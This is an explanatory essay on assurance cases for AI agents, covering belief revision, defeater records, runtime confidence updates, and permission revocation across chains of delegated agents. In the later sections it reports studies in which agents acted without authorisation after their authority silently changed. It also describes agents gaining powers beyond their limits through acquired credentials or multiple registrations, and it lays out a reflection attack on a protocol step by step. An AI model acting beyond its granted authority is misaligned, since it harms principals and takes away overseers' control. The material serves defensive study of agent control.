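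The accompanying guidelines list safeguards that a safety case should include. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and monitoring that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public deployment. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the safeguards could provide evidence and enforcement points, but a developer would still have to state a precise claim and explain why they are enough to establish it. Zvi thought that fully implementing the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice but did not know whether it would be sufficient.

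By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as something it already used. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among its new processes and says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. It also searches systematically for rebutting defeaters by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. This is all OpenAI's own account of its practice. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that its reviews can change an outcome, though it doesn't show how rigorous the underlying arguments are.

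On 30 November, the company went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such an assurance case would be about G's underlying model, so M's owners would still need their own evidence that S's key is secret and that telephone orders go through the same check as everything else.

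## How to revise an assurance argument when evidence contradicts it

Suppose M's owners have finished their assurance case when Alice complains. G has been placing orders of up to $2,000, as its token allows, but she says she agreed to only $200 an order. S keeps a copy of every consent screen, and the one for this permission shows $200. The top claim was that Alice authorised every order M accepts from G, so some part of the argument must be wrong. The owners have to decide which part, and how much of the rest they can still believe.

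### Why deduction cannot withdraw a conclusion

The part of the argument that concerns Alice's consent rests on four beliefs:

```
s   the token bears S's signature
p   S signs only after Alice approves a consent screen
k   only S can use the key
r   if s, p and k, then Alice agreed to the permission in the token
```

Together they imply a fifth statement, a, that Alice agreed to the permission in the token. The stored screen shows that a is false.

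Ordinary deduction gives the owners no way to take a back. If `Cn(X)` stands for everything that follows from a set of statements X, then deduction obeys this rule, called monotony:

```
if X ⊆ Y, then Cn(X) ⊆ Cn(Y)
```

New premises can add conclusions but never remove any. If the owners add "not a" to their four beliefs, they can still derive a. They can also derive any other statement, including that Alice authorised $50,000 worth of laptops, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. In BAN logic, which has no "not", the owners could not express the conflict.

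### Expansion, contraction and revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of how to change beliefs, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes to legal codes, which raise a similar problem when a legislature repeals a rule that other rules depend on.

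AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set B that already contains everything that follows from it. No real person believes all the consequences of their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interpreted B as what a person is committed to believing. There are three ways to change B:

- Expansion, `B + x`, adds the statement x and removes nothing, so `B + x = Cn(B ∪ {x})`.
- Contraction, `B ÷ x`, removes x, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
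- Revision, `B * x`, adds x and removes whatever would contradict it.

An owner who merely doubts that Alice agreed needs contraction, which leaves the question open. An owner who has seen the stored screen needs revision. The Levi identity defines revision through the other two operations:

```
B * x = (B ÷ not x) + x
```

Here x is "not a". The owners first remove a and then add "not a".

AGM lays down six basic postulates for revision:

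| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | `B * x = Cn(B * x)` | The new set contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | `x ∈ B * x` | The new information is accepted |
| Inclusion | `B * x ⊆ B + x` | Revision adds no more than expansion would |
| Vacuity | if `not x ∉ B`, then `B * x = B + x` | If x contradicts nothing, nothing has to go |
| Consistency | `B * x` is consistent if x is | Accepting x does not create a contradiction |
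| Extensionality | if x and y are equivalent, `B * x = B * y` | The wording of the new information makes no difference |

*AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) summarises the principles of belief revision in order of priority. A reasoner should accept the new information, avoid contradictions, and otherwise keep as many old beliefs as possible. The paper also notes that this kind of revision treats the new information as correct beyond doubt, an assumption that rarely holds for a customer's complaint.

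Five postulates for contraction are similar. For instance, contracting a belief set B by x may not add any beliefs, and it must leave B unchanged if x was not in B. A sixth postulate, recovery, is more controversial and causes problems for assurance cases.

### Four explanations of one complaint

To accept "not a", the owners must give up at least one of the four beliefs. If they give up exactly one, they have four options:

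| Given up | Kept | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| s | p, k, r | M's software accepted a token that S had not signed |
| p | s, k, r | S signed this token without Alice's approval of a screen for it |
| k | s, p, r | Somebody else used S's key |
| r | s, p, k | Alice approved a screen and S signed, but the token differs from the screen |

Each set of three beliefs is as large as it can be without implying a, which makes it a remainder in AGM terms. Logic alone does not favour one remainder over another, because each explains the stored screen and leaves out one belief.

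The owners might try to avoid the choice by keeping only what all four remainders share, a method called full meet contraction. But every belief is missing from one of them:

```
{p, k, r} ∩ {s, k, r} ∩ {s, p, r} ∩ {s, p, k} = ∅
```

If owners followed this rule, a wrong number on a web page would lead them to stop believing that S had signed the token and that only S could use its key.

In partial meet contraction, AGM's solution, the reasoner selects the best remainders and keeps only the beliefs they all share. If the owners suspect p and r equally, they select the remainders that drop one or the other, and so keep s and k. The main theorem of the 1985 theory is that an operation on a belief set satisfies all six contraction postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. The postulates therefore allow any selection, so the owners need another reason to prefer one.

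### Ranking the beliefs

Gärdenfors proposed that people should choose which beliefs to give up by epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of how reluctant they are to give up each one. A scientist who gets a surprising reading would normally doubt the reading before doubting a law of nature, since the law explains far more. The ranking has to respect logic, so if x implies y, then y must be at least as entrenched as x, because nobody can give up y and consistently keep x. "x and y" is only as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two.

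M's owners could rank their beliefs by the quality of the evidence. Anyone can recheck the signature in a moment, so s gets the highest rank, 4. S keeps its key in tamper-resistant hardware, so k gets 3. A reviewer has read the code that waits for Alice's approval, so p gets 2. Nobody has tested the code that copies the limit from the screen to the token, so r gets 1. The conclusion a also has rank 1, because s, k and p alone do not imply it.

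Gärdenfors's rule for removing a is to keep a belief q only if "a or q" is more entrenched than a alone:

| Belief | Rank of "a or q" | Compared with a (rank 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 4 | Higher | Keep |
| k | 3 | Higher | Keep |
| p | 2 | Higher | Keep |
| r | 1 | The same | Give up |

The last row follows because r is true whenever a is, so "a or r" is equivalent to r. The owners are left with s, p, k and "not a", so they suspect the translation between the screen and the token. A programmer might then find that the screen showed an early draft of the permission while the token was based on a later one.

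Given the present evidence, the ranking shows which belief to give up, but it doesn't establish that r is false. A thief with S's key could have produced the same token and left the same stored screen. More than one belief may be false, and a method that keeps as many beliefs as possible will tend to stop at the first sufficient explanation.

Entrenchment in Gärdenfors's sense also depends on how useful a belief is, which is a dangerous standard in security. S's managers would find it useful to keep believing k, because giving it up would mean replacing the key and every token signed with it. They should rank k by the evidence that the key is safe. Writing down the ranking before any incident would help, because nobody would yet know which belief will be disruptive to give up.

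### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

Suppose S tells M on Friday, "Alice's limit is $200." If Alice had agreed to $200 from the start, M's old belief was wrong, and Monday's order for $1,900 was never authorised. If she lowered the limit on Thursday, M's belief was right until then, and Monday's order was authorised. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave the standard account of this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991). They call the first case revision, which corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, and the second update, which changes beliefs to match a change in the world.

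Only the first situation is evidence against the assurance case. An owner who mistakes it for the second will change the limit in the database but leave the faulty translation in place, where it could affect the next customer. An owner who makes the opposite mistake would investigate a consent screen that worked correctly. S could prevent both mistakes by including the time the new limit took effect.

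Protocols involve both kinds of change. Hunter and Delgrande (2007), in *Belief Change and Cryptographic Protocol Verification*, point out that logics in the BAN family deal with changing beliefs but have no explicit model of belief change, only special-purpose axioms. In their account, sending a message changes the world in a predictable way, so the sender updates its beliefs. Receiving a message may only inform the recipient of something already true, so the recipient revises its beliefs. They acknowledge that every message received also results from an earlier act of sending, but the recipient usually can't tell who sent it.

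### A reflected challenge

Hunter and Delgrande's example is a protocol that P uses to find out whether Q is active on the network. P and Q share the key `K_PQ`:

```
(1)  P → Q:  {N_P}K_PQ
(2)  Q → P:  N_P
```

Only P and Q can decrypt the first message, so when the nonce comes back, P concludes that Q must have read it. An intruder, I, can defeat this without knowing the key, by sending P's own challenge back:

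```
(1)   P → I:  {N_P}K_PQ     (I intercepts the message to Q)
(1′)  I → P:  {N_P}K_PQ     (I poses as Q and starts a new run)
(2′)  P → I:  N_P
(2)   I → P:  N_P
```

P takes message 1′ for a challenge from Q and answers it as the protocol requires. The intruder then returns P's answer as the reply to the original challenge. P now believes that Q is active, although Q has sent nothing.

BAN logic cannot show that this protocol is insecure, because it assumes that principals recognise messages they sent themselves. Under that assumption, P would discard message 1′, so the attack could not happen. Hunter and Delgrande call the assumption ad hoc and often unjustified in practice. A strict BAN analyst would also leave out message 2 because it is unencrypted, and so could not prove that Q was active. The failed proof would be a useful warning, but it would not demonstrate an attack.

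In their own model, a state of the world lists which principals hold which keys and messages, and P's beliefs are the states P considers possible. When P sends a message, it replaces each of these states with every state that sending the message could produce. When P receives a message, it keeps only the states compatible with the message that take the fewest actions to reach from its previous beliefs.

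P also has to remember what it has sent, because it can't interpret a returned nonce without knowing the challenge. Standard AGM operators use only present beliefs and the new information, so Hunter and Delgrande use an operation they call belief evolution. P works out what each observation implies about the initial state, revises its initial beliefs accordingly, and then replays its actions from there.

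In the attack, this leaves P with at least one possible state in which Q never received the nonce. P is therefore not entitled to believe that Q is active, whichever revision operator the analyst uses. P can conclude only that either Q decrypted the challenge or P did so itself without realising.

The analysis gets this right partly because Hunter and Delgrande wrote "P or Q" into the formula for what P observes. An analyst who had not thought of a reflection attack might have written "Q" and proved the protocol correct. The method therefore depends on careful idealisation, and a prover with a Dolev–Yao attacker would be better at finding the attack. Hunter and Delgrande present the method as an illustration rather than a rival protocol logic, and it does not cover beliefs about other principals' beliefs. But it gives P a principled way to abandon a false belief, which BAN's rules cannot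 provide.

### Accepting only part of a report

Alice might complain, "The screen showed $200, so somebody must have stolen S's key." She is a good source on what she saw, but she has no special knowledge of S's hardware. AGM's success postulate would require the owners to accept the whole sentence.

Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, deals with a similar case. A doctor tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient has good reason to believe the first part and little reason to believe the second. Hunter represents this by grouping the possible states of the world into cells, so that the patient trusts the doctor to tell one cell from another but not to distinguish states within a cell:

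```
cell 1:  sick, diamond real        sick, diamond fake
cell 2:  healthy, diamond real     healthy, diamond fake
```

The doctor's report describes the second state in cell 1. Before revising, the patient replaces the report with the whole cell, so he learns only that he is sick. Hunter concludes that the patient now believes he is sick and still believes the diamond is real. This conclusion requires an ordering that prefers states with fewer changes. The simpler ordering Hunter assumes for the example treats both states in cell 1 as equally plausible, so it would leave the patient undecided about the diamond.

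M's owners could trust Alice to tell a $200 screen from a $2,000 one, but not to know whether a key has been stolen. They would then accept the first half of her complaint and keep k. BAN's `controls` also limits which subjects each party is believed on, but Hunter's method adds a way to extract the trustworthy part of a mixed statement.

The cells represent a source's expertise but not its honesty. A customer who regrets an expensive order knows what the screen showed but has a reason to misreport it. Hunter and Booth (2015) show in *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision* that their version of the method is manipulable, meaning that sources can sometimes gain by passing on misleading information. They also introduce degrees of trust, so that when reports conflict, the most trusted one prevails. For a dispute between Alice and S, the most trustworthy source would be a record that neither could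 have altered alone, such as a copy of the screen signed by Alice's device.

### Withdrawing support in an assurance case

AGM's operations are useful for describing what happens when a defeater appears in an assurance case. This comparison is an interpretation, not an established assurance method.

In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the claim it attacks, and every claim above it, unsupported. As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains, the claim remains unsupported if investigators sustain an exploratory defeater, which is a general doubt about the claim's support, but becomes false if they sustain an exact defeater, which contradicts the claim. In AGM terms, the first outcome resembles contraction and the second resembles revision.

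Alice's first complaint leaves the claim about her consent unsupported, and the stored screen shows that the claim is false, at least for her token. Either way, the top claim loses its support because it depends on her consent. The owners can keep the proof about M's protocol and the tests of the enforcement point, since those parts of the tree retain whatever support they had. Whether G may go on ordering during the investigation is a separate decision.

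Assurance 2.0 is stricter than AGM in a way that suits an investigation. After minimal revision, the owners would fully believe s, p and k again as soon as they blamed r. If they instead record a defeater against each of the four beliefs, the top claim remains unsupported until someone checks all four. This is slower, but it protects the owners from accepting a convenient explanation while a thief still has the key.

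### The order of investigation

The owners still have to decide what to check first. If a deployed system really is unsafe, Barrett and colleagues note, finding the decisive fault early reduces the time during which people are exposed to it. They recommend starting with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument. For the rest, they propose a score:

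```
            w₁ × probability  +  w₂ × impact
score  =    --------------------------------
                     w₃ × effort
```

Probability is the estimated chance that investigators will sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if they refuted it. Effort is the relative work involved, and the team chooses the weights.

They apply this to the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days, part of the case that Bloomfield and Rushby later reanalysed. Defeater D1 is historical evidence that new attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. D2 is evidence that managers under pressure to keep a system online have not followed the shutdown procedure. With hypothetical inputs, confidence in the seven-day claim starts at 0.17. Refuting D1 would raise it to 0.25, and refuting D2 to 0.20.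 With all weights set to 1, the scores are:

```
D1:  (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38
D2:  (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85
```

The team should therefore investigate D1 first. But the impact figures are so small next to the probabilities that they hardly affect the result. Without impact, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and the ranking would not change. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

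For Alice's complaint, the owners may have reason to investigate other beliefs before the least entrenched one. They should recheck the signature immediately because it takes only a second, even though s is the belief they trust most. They should also check k early, under the rule about wide changes, because a stolen key is unlikely but would require S to replace every token. They suspect r most, but testing the translation takes longer.

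The scoring method also assumes that defeaters are independent, but these four are not. Suppose the owners think that exactly one of the four beliefs is false, and that the probability of it being the false one is 0.70 for r, 0.20 for p, 0.08 for k and 0.02 for s. If they then confirm p from S's logs, they must divide the other probabilities by 0.80. The probability that r is false rises to 0.875, and the probability that somebody else has used the key rises from 0.08 to 0.10. Every refuted defeater makes the remaining ones more likely, so the owners should recalculate after each result. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that real defeaters may depend on one another and leave a method for such cases to future work.

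### Keeping a record of each doubt

The person who investigates a complaint may have left the company by the time a similar one arrives. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers on assurance cases and related forms of documentation, and derives 16 criteria for recording a defeater properly. For instance, the record should state how the problem was found, which version of the system it affects, what risk remains after the fix, and what would justify reopening it.

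Their template organises this information under six questions. A card for Alice's complaint might contain:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The token allows $2,000 an order; the stored screen shows $200. Attacks the claim that users agree to the permissions in their tokens |
| Why? | The case assumes that the screen and the token use the same draft of the permission |
| Who? | Alice reported it; an engineer and an outside auditor investigated |
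| When? | After a user edits a permission before approving it |
| Where? | S's consent page and the code that writes tokens |
| How? | S now creates both from one saved record; reopen this card if either program changes |

The last entry is particularly valuable because whoever rewrites the consent page in two years can learn from it that the assurance case depends on a seemingly unimportant detail of the code.

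Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems, a small drone that has to detect other aircraft and a molecular program built from DNA. They also published twelve more cards covering seven systems. On the drone card, they recorded that disagreements between sensors delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. The argument had treated multiple sensors as a safeguard, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify shared errors. On the molecular card, they wrote down assumptions about reaction speeds that the original argument had left unstated.

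There is little evidence yet that the cards are useful. The same team designed the template and filled in the examples, and it has not yet run user studies. Completed cards also need checking. The drone card describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaching a two-second requirement, without explaining how. Gohar and colleagues warn that a developer could fill a repository with trivial defeaters and leave out the serious ones, which would make a weak case look thoroughly examined.

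### Updating confidence while the system runs

Defeaters usually arrive one at a time, but a running system can produce evidence continuously. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use this evidence to adjust confidence in particular claims. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r₊ favourable and r₋ unfavourable observations, they are:

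```
belief       =  r₊ / (r₊ + r₋ + 2)
disbelief    =  r₋ / (r₊ + r₋ + 2)
uncertainty  =   2 / (r₊ + r₋ + 2)
```

With no observations, the opinion consists entirely of uncertainty. This lets the owners distinguish an untested claim from one with equally strong evidence for and against it.

Simply adding up observations can have the unwelcome effect of raising belief in a claim after a new counterexample. Suppose S compares tokens with stored screens in batches of ten. The first batch has eight matches and two mismatches, so belief that they agree is 8/12, or 0.67. The second has nine matches and one mismatch. Together, the batches give 17/22, or 0.77, so belief has risen even though S has just found another customer whose token does not match what she approved.

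Herd and colleagues want a violation to lower confidence immediately. Their rule first combines the new evidence with the old, which reduces uncertainty, and then moves part of the belief to disbelief according to the violations in the latest batch. A batch without violations moves no belief to disbelief, so confidence grows gradually. They accept that this departs from standard Bayesian updating because they consider a prompt warning more important than an exact probability.

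They tested the method in a driving simulator on software that detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 with almost no uncertainty. They added some uncertainty because the test images might not represent real roads. During a simulated drive, a monitor examined ten frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the software missed at least half the nearby cones in a frame.

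When the software missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, belief fell quickly and recovered slowly. By the end of that drive, the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. Belief rose gradually in a stretch without violations, while a short night-time scene left much uncertainty because it provided few observations. These results show that the rule behaves as intended in a handful of simulated scenes, but not that its thresholds would produce useful warnings on a real road.

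The simulator also supplied the correct position of every cone, which a real car does not have. S has an advantage here because it can compare each token with the screen Alice approved. But the method assumes batches are independent, and a programming error could affect every permission until somebody fixes it.

Subjective logic also has a more basic limitation in Alice's case. Although a claim such as "the software detects most cones" can survive a few failures, a single counterexample disproves the claim that every order M accepts is authorised. It would be a mistake for the owners to hold a belief of 0.95 in that claim if they had already found an unauthorised order that M accepted. They could use subjective logic to notice that mismatches are becoming more common, but they should withdraw the claim at the first confirmed mismatch.

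### When a withdrawn claim returns

AGM's recovery postulate says that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything the person believed before:

```
B ⊆ (B ÷ x) + x
```

This seems right for somebody who briefly thinks she has lost a dollar and then finds it in her pocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When she discovers that the book is a novel, she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery implies that she should again believe Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for either came from the novel.

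Evidence in an assurance case can fail in the same way. Suppose an audit reports that S's live key is secure (l) and that its backup copy is secure (b). The owners then learn that the auditors examined the wrong machine, so they withdraw even the weaker claim that at least one copy is secure (l or b). A technician later establishes that at least one copy is secure, but not which. When the owners add "l or b" again, recovery restores both l and b. They would then conclude that nobody else can use the key, although an attacker may have the other copy.

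This happens because B must contain all its logical consequences. If B contains l, it also contains "if l or b, then l", because l makes that conditional true. The conditional does not imply "l or b", so it can remain after the contraction, and AGM's rule of minimal loss keeps it. When "l or b" is added back, it and the conditional together imply l, so l returns too. The same happens for b.

Belief bases avoid this problem. A base lists the statements somebody holds directly, and their other beliefs are only consequences of that list. If the base contains l and b, the owners must delete both to stop it implying "l or b". The conditional was never on the list, so it disappears too. When the technician reports, the owners add "l or b" and get nothing more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, recovery holds for AGM's closed belief sets but not for models of belief change that use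 bases.

An assurance case is much more like a base than a closed set, because it is a finite document that lists each claim and its support. Treating it as a base removes the strongest objection to using ideas from belief revision here, but requires giving up one of AGM's six contraction postulates.

Bases have their own drawback. In some approaches, as Falakh and colleagues explain, the wording of a base can affect the result even when the logical content is the same. Suppose the owners learn that an intruder has copied the live key. If they listed l and b separately, they can delete l and keep b, but if they wrote "l and b" as a single entry, deleting it loses both. Separate entries work better when the evidence concerns one copy of the key, but they are misleading when the whole audit turns out to be worthless. The owners can handle both cases by recording the audit as the support for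 each claim. Withdrawing the audit then withdraws each claim that has no other support. Computer scientists built truth maintenance systems on this principle in the late 1970s, before AGM existed.

The same record helps answer a question that Barrett and colleagues leave open, whether refuting a defeater should restore the earlier confidence or increase it. The answer depends on what the investigators learned. If they find that Alice misread the screen, they know no more than before about how S translates other permissions, so confidence in r should return to its earlier level. If they refute her complaint by comparing 1,000 tokens with their stored screens and finding no mismatch, they have tested a belief that nobody had tested before, so confidence in r should be higher than it was before she complained.

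## How an agent's permissions can follow the evidence for them

While M's owners investigate Alice's complaint, G still holds a token that lets it place orders of up to $2,000 each. The token has S's genuine signature and doesn't expire for another week, so M's server keeps accepting G's orders. A $1,500 order that M approved this morning may also be waiting for the warehouse to open. Withdrawing a claim from the assurance case won't stop the new orders or the waiting one unless the case is connected to M's enforcement point.

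### Approvals that outlast their reasons

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, calls one form of this problem workflow authorisation drift. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) discusses OWASP's example, in which a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the agent completes the purchase with the old token. OWASP recommends authorising each action afresh and keeping permissions short-lived and specific to one task.

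Agents are poor at noticing such changes themselves. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a preprint, describes tests of an agent whose instructions allowed it to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. When the authority changed without any signal, every model acted without authorisation in most cases. When there was still a permitted way to proceed, the models found it in 9 (Qwen) to 30 (GPT) of 42 cases. M therefore needs its own check at the moment an order takes effect, based on up-to-date information about what G may do.

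### From evidence to authority

Shajari, an independent researcher, proposes Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA) to supply that information. The proposal appears in an unreviewed, single-author preprint, and Shajari has applied for patents on related methods.

Suppose S has fixed its consent page, and Alice has approved a $2,000 limit on a screen that correctly showed that amount. S has also compared 1,000 new tokens with their stored screens and found no mismatches. A month later, S replaces the software that writes tokens. ACCA would handle the change as follows.

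It begins by sorting the evidence. A piece of evidence e counts only if it passes two tests:

```
e is eligible  =  e is valid now  and  e applies to the current state
```

Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It applies if present conditions match those under which it was obtained. The comparison of 1,000 tokens is still valid but no longer applies, because it concerns software that S has stopped using. An expiry date on the report would not reveal this.

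Eligible evidence supports claims, such as "tokens match the screens that users approved". A policy then determines how much authority the supported claims justify. M's policy might allow G the full $2,000 while that claim has support and only $200 without it. Another merchant could reasonably apply a different policy to the same evidence. The result is G's effective authority:

```
effective authority  =  F(ceiling, state, eligible evidence, claims, policy)
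effective authority  ≤  ceiling
```

The ceiling is the most that the principal, Alice, has allowed. Authority includes permitted actions, spending limits, rights to delegate and the need for human approval, so ≤ means "no more permissive in any respect". New evidence can restore or widen G's effective authority within the ceiling, but only Alice or someone entitled to act for her can raise the ceiling.

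To avoid recalculating everything whenever anything changes, ACCA keeps a graph of dependencies:

```
token-writing software → comparison of 1,000 tokens → "tokens match screens" → G's limit
```

When S replaces the software, the system follows the arrows to find what it must re-examine. G's limit may be unaffected, for instance because S has already tested the new software and the test supports the same claim. Some paths bypass the evidence, as when a policy refers directly to the time of day.

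This scheme doesn't prevent the problem Alice originally complained about, because ACCA takes the ceiling as given. If S shows her $200 but records $2,000, the system will hold G to $2,000. M can reduce the damage by making G's authority depend on the claim that the token matches the screen. A credible complaint then removes support for that claim, and G's limit falls while the owners investigate.

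### An order approved under epoch 41

An authority epoch is a counter that goes up whenever an agent's effective authority changes. Every approval carries the epoch in which it was issued. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. Before a worker program submits it, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A worker that treats the queued order as already approved would submit it, but an enforcement point that compares the approval's epoch with the current one refuses it. The agent must then apply again under epoch 42, if the policy allows.

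Nobody edited the policy in this example, so a system that cancels approvals only when someone changes a rule would have allowed the order. The epoch counter goes up whether authority narrows or widens, so a higher epoch does not mean more authority.

An approval can become outdated while the agent's general authority stays the same. Suppose an agent may place orders up to $10,000, and a compliance officer approves an $8,000 order but then withdraws the approval. The epoch counter stays at 42 because the agent's limit has not changed. ACCA provides an optional second counter for such cases, although Shajari's prototype does not implement it.

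Comparing epochs also leaves a gap between the check and the sale. G's authority might narrow after M finds that an order's epoch is current but before M records the sale. M can close this gap by comparing the epoch and recording the sale in one database transaction, much as it must check and update Alice's weekly total in one step. If an outside payment company completes the sale, M can check the epoch immediately before calling the company, but the gap remains unless the company also checks the epoch.

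### Tests in one trading system

Shajari built the prototype on an open-source trading program, AI Hedge Fund, with a simulated broker. The tests made these changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a share order, an options order and an unlisted kind of trade | The share order reaches the broker; the prototype refuses the others |
| A less thoroughly assessed model replaces the original | The agent's authority narrows |
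| The market leaves the conditions covered by the evidence, then returns to them | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent loses live trading; later both return |
| The same market change occurs under two policies | One allows $1,000 and no live trading; the other allows $5,000 and live trading |
| Somebody changes the dashboard's colour theme | Authority and epoch stay the same |
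| An approval from epoch 1 arrives during epoch 2 | The prototype refuses it, and the broker receives nothing |

The third test best illustrates the main idea because only the market changed, while the agent, its credentials and the evidence stayed the same. However, the broker was part of the prototype, and the test of the old approval sent that approval directly to the enforcement point instead of queuing it. Shajari points out that this shows nothing about an outside broker that does not check epochs.

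The trading results rest on 48 scenario tests, supported by 25 tests of the general mechanism. Another 20 tests used invented security operations, and Shajari does not count them as evidence that the method works in a second domain. Comparing two epochs took about 0.08 microseconds, and recalculating authority took 3.6 microseconds. Those times were measured with the security-operations configuration and exclude networks, databases and the language model.

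One person designed the framework, wrote the prototype and chose the scenarios. The tests also supplied each change directly, so they could not show whether a monitor would have noticed it. The results are reasonable evidence that the program does what its design specifies, but they do not estimate how many bad orders it would stop in practice.

### Cancelling a chain of agents

Lowering G's authority may not affect work that G has already passed on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider authority that outlives the program that first held it. Their term "carrier" covers anything that can keep, pass on or exercise authority, such as a sub-agent, a credential, a queued message, a timer or a reservation.

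The central example is a worker that serves two customers, A and B. While working for A, it queues a message and makes a reservation with a supplier. A's controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the original token and sees that its own program has exited. Even though all of this has happened, another worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the shared worker would also stop its legitimate work for B.

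Zhu and Wang's solution starts with a cut, a permanent entry in a central ledger that retires A's permission and prevents anyone from issuing new authority under it. Each service that can produce an effect then sets a fence, a point in its own log after which it refuses every action that relies on the retired permission. The services don't need synchronised clocks, because each one only has to check whether an action came before or after its own fence.

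A task's authority may have more than one source, so the system records each set of permissions that would be sufficient by itself. If the task needs permission from either A or B, the sets are {A} and {B}. If A then withdraws permission, exactly the same task may continue after a fresh decision that relies on B's permission alone. If the task needs permission from both, the only set is {A, B}, and A's withdrawal ends it.

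Messages between services must be tracked separately, because two services can each correctly report that they have no outstanding work while a message is travelling between them. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, and the system must match every record of sending with exactly one outcome: acceptance, refusal at a fence or enforced expiry.

When all the accounts balance, a verifier can certify that A's permission has reached quiescence. For each listed service p, this means:

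```
if p accepts an action under the retired permission, then
    p accepted it before p's fence, and the certificate accounts for it
```

The other verdicts are "not quiescent", when the verifier has found something still active, and "indeterminate", when evidence is missing. Waiting longer does not turn either verdict into success.

Zhu and Wang prove that the certificate is never wrong, given assumptions that are hard to meet. The list of services must be complete, every delegation must pass through the central issuer, and each service must keep an accurate log. Alice's protocol, as described so far, does not meet the second assumption, because G can sign a certificate for H without contacting S. To meet it, S would have to approve each delegation, as Patil's Delegation Authority Service does.

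The tests used no outside services. In two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only made the cut, an already scheduled effect still went through. Two runs with both a cut and fences stopped it, as did one with a restart and one with an outdated process. All 17 outcomes matched expectations, and a separate checker accepted the 17 records and rejected all 44 altered versions. The contrast between the runs shows why cancellation is insufficient, but a few scripted runs are little evidence of how often real services would meet the assumptions. This paper is also a preprint.

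### What must stop when Alice withdraws consent

Suppose S has approved G's delegation to H, and Alice withdraws her consent at 10:00. S makes the cut at once, and M sets up its fence five seconds later. H also runs a daily price check, which Alice and another customer, Bob, have separately authorised.

| Action | What should happen |
|---|---|
| M accepted H's order for $300 of paper at 9:58 | The order stands, and the certificate lists it |
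| H's order for $450 reaches M at 10:00:02 | M may still accept it, but the certificate must account for it |
| H's next order arrives at 10:00:06 | M refuses it, although H's certificate has not expired |
| H has scheduled a repeat order for Monday | M deletes it or refuses it on Monday |
| G asks S to approve another sub-agent at 10:01 | S refuses |
| H's request to a delivery firm, sent at 9:59, has not arrived | There is no certificate of quiescence until the system knows its outcome |
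| H runs its daily price check | It continues after a fresh decision based on Bob's permission alone |

The first row applies if the warehouse ships accepted orders without another check. If M checks permissions again before shipping, it can also stop the 9:58 order, but the extra check might delay legitimate deliveries.

The second row affects M's assurance case, whose top claim covers orders that M accepts "while the permission is in force". If Alice's permission ends at 10:00, the $450 order makes that claim false. If it ends when M's fence goes up, the claim is true, but Alice has to be told that withdrawing consent takes a few seconds to take effect.

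The fence, like AITH's one-second notice, depends on a message that an attacker can block, so those seconds could become hours. Until S's message arrives, M keeps accepting orders and the verdict remains indeterminate.

### Resources that arrive after the permission

An agent can also gain authority by buying something. Suppose G spends $1,900 at M on supplies that come with a trade account, and anyone with the login can order $10,000 of goods on credit. The purchase is within Alice's limits, but the account gives G a power she never considered.

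Zhu and Wang (2026) give a similar example in another preprint, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. An agent is allowed to spend $20 on a computer that can only read data. The price, payment and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. A spending limit may not help at all if the resource is free. In another example, an agent allowed one active worker registers under four names and gets four free workers. A refund can also return the money without cancelling the credential, so the agent keeps a power it hasn't paid for.

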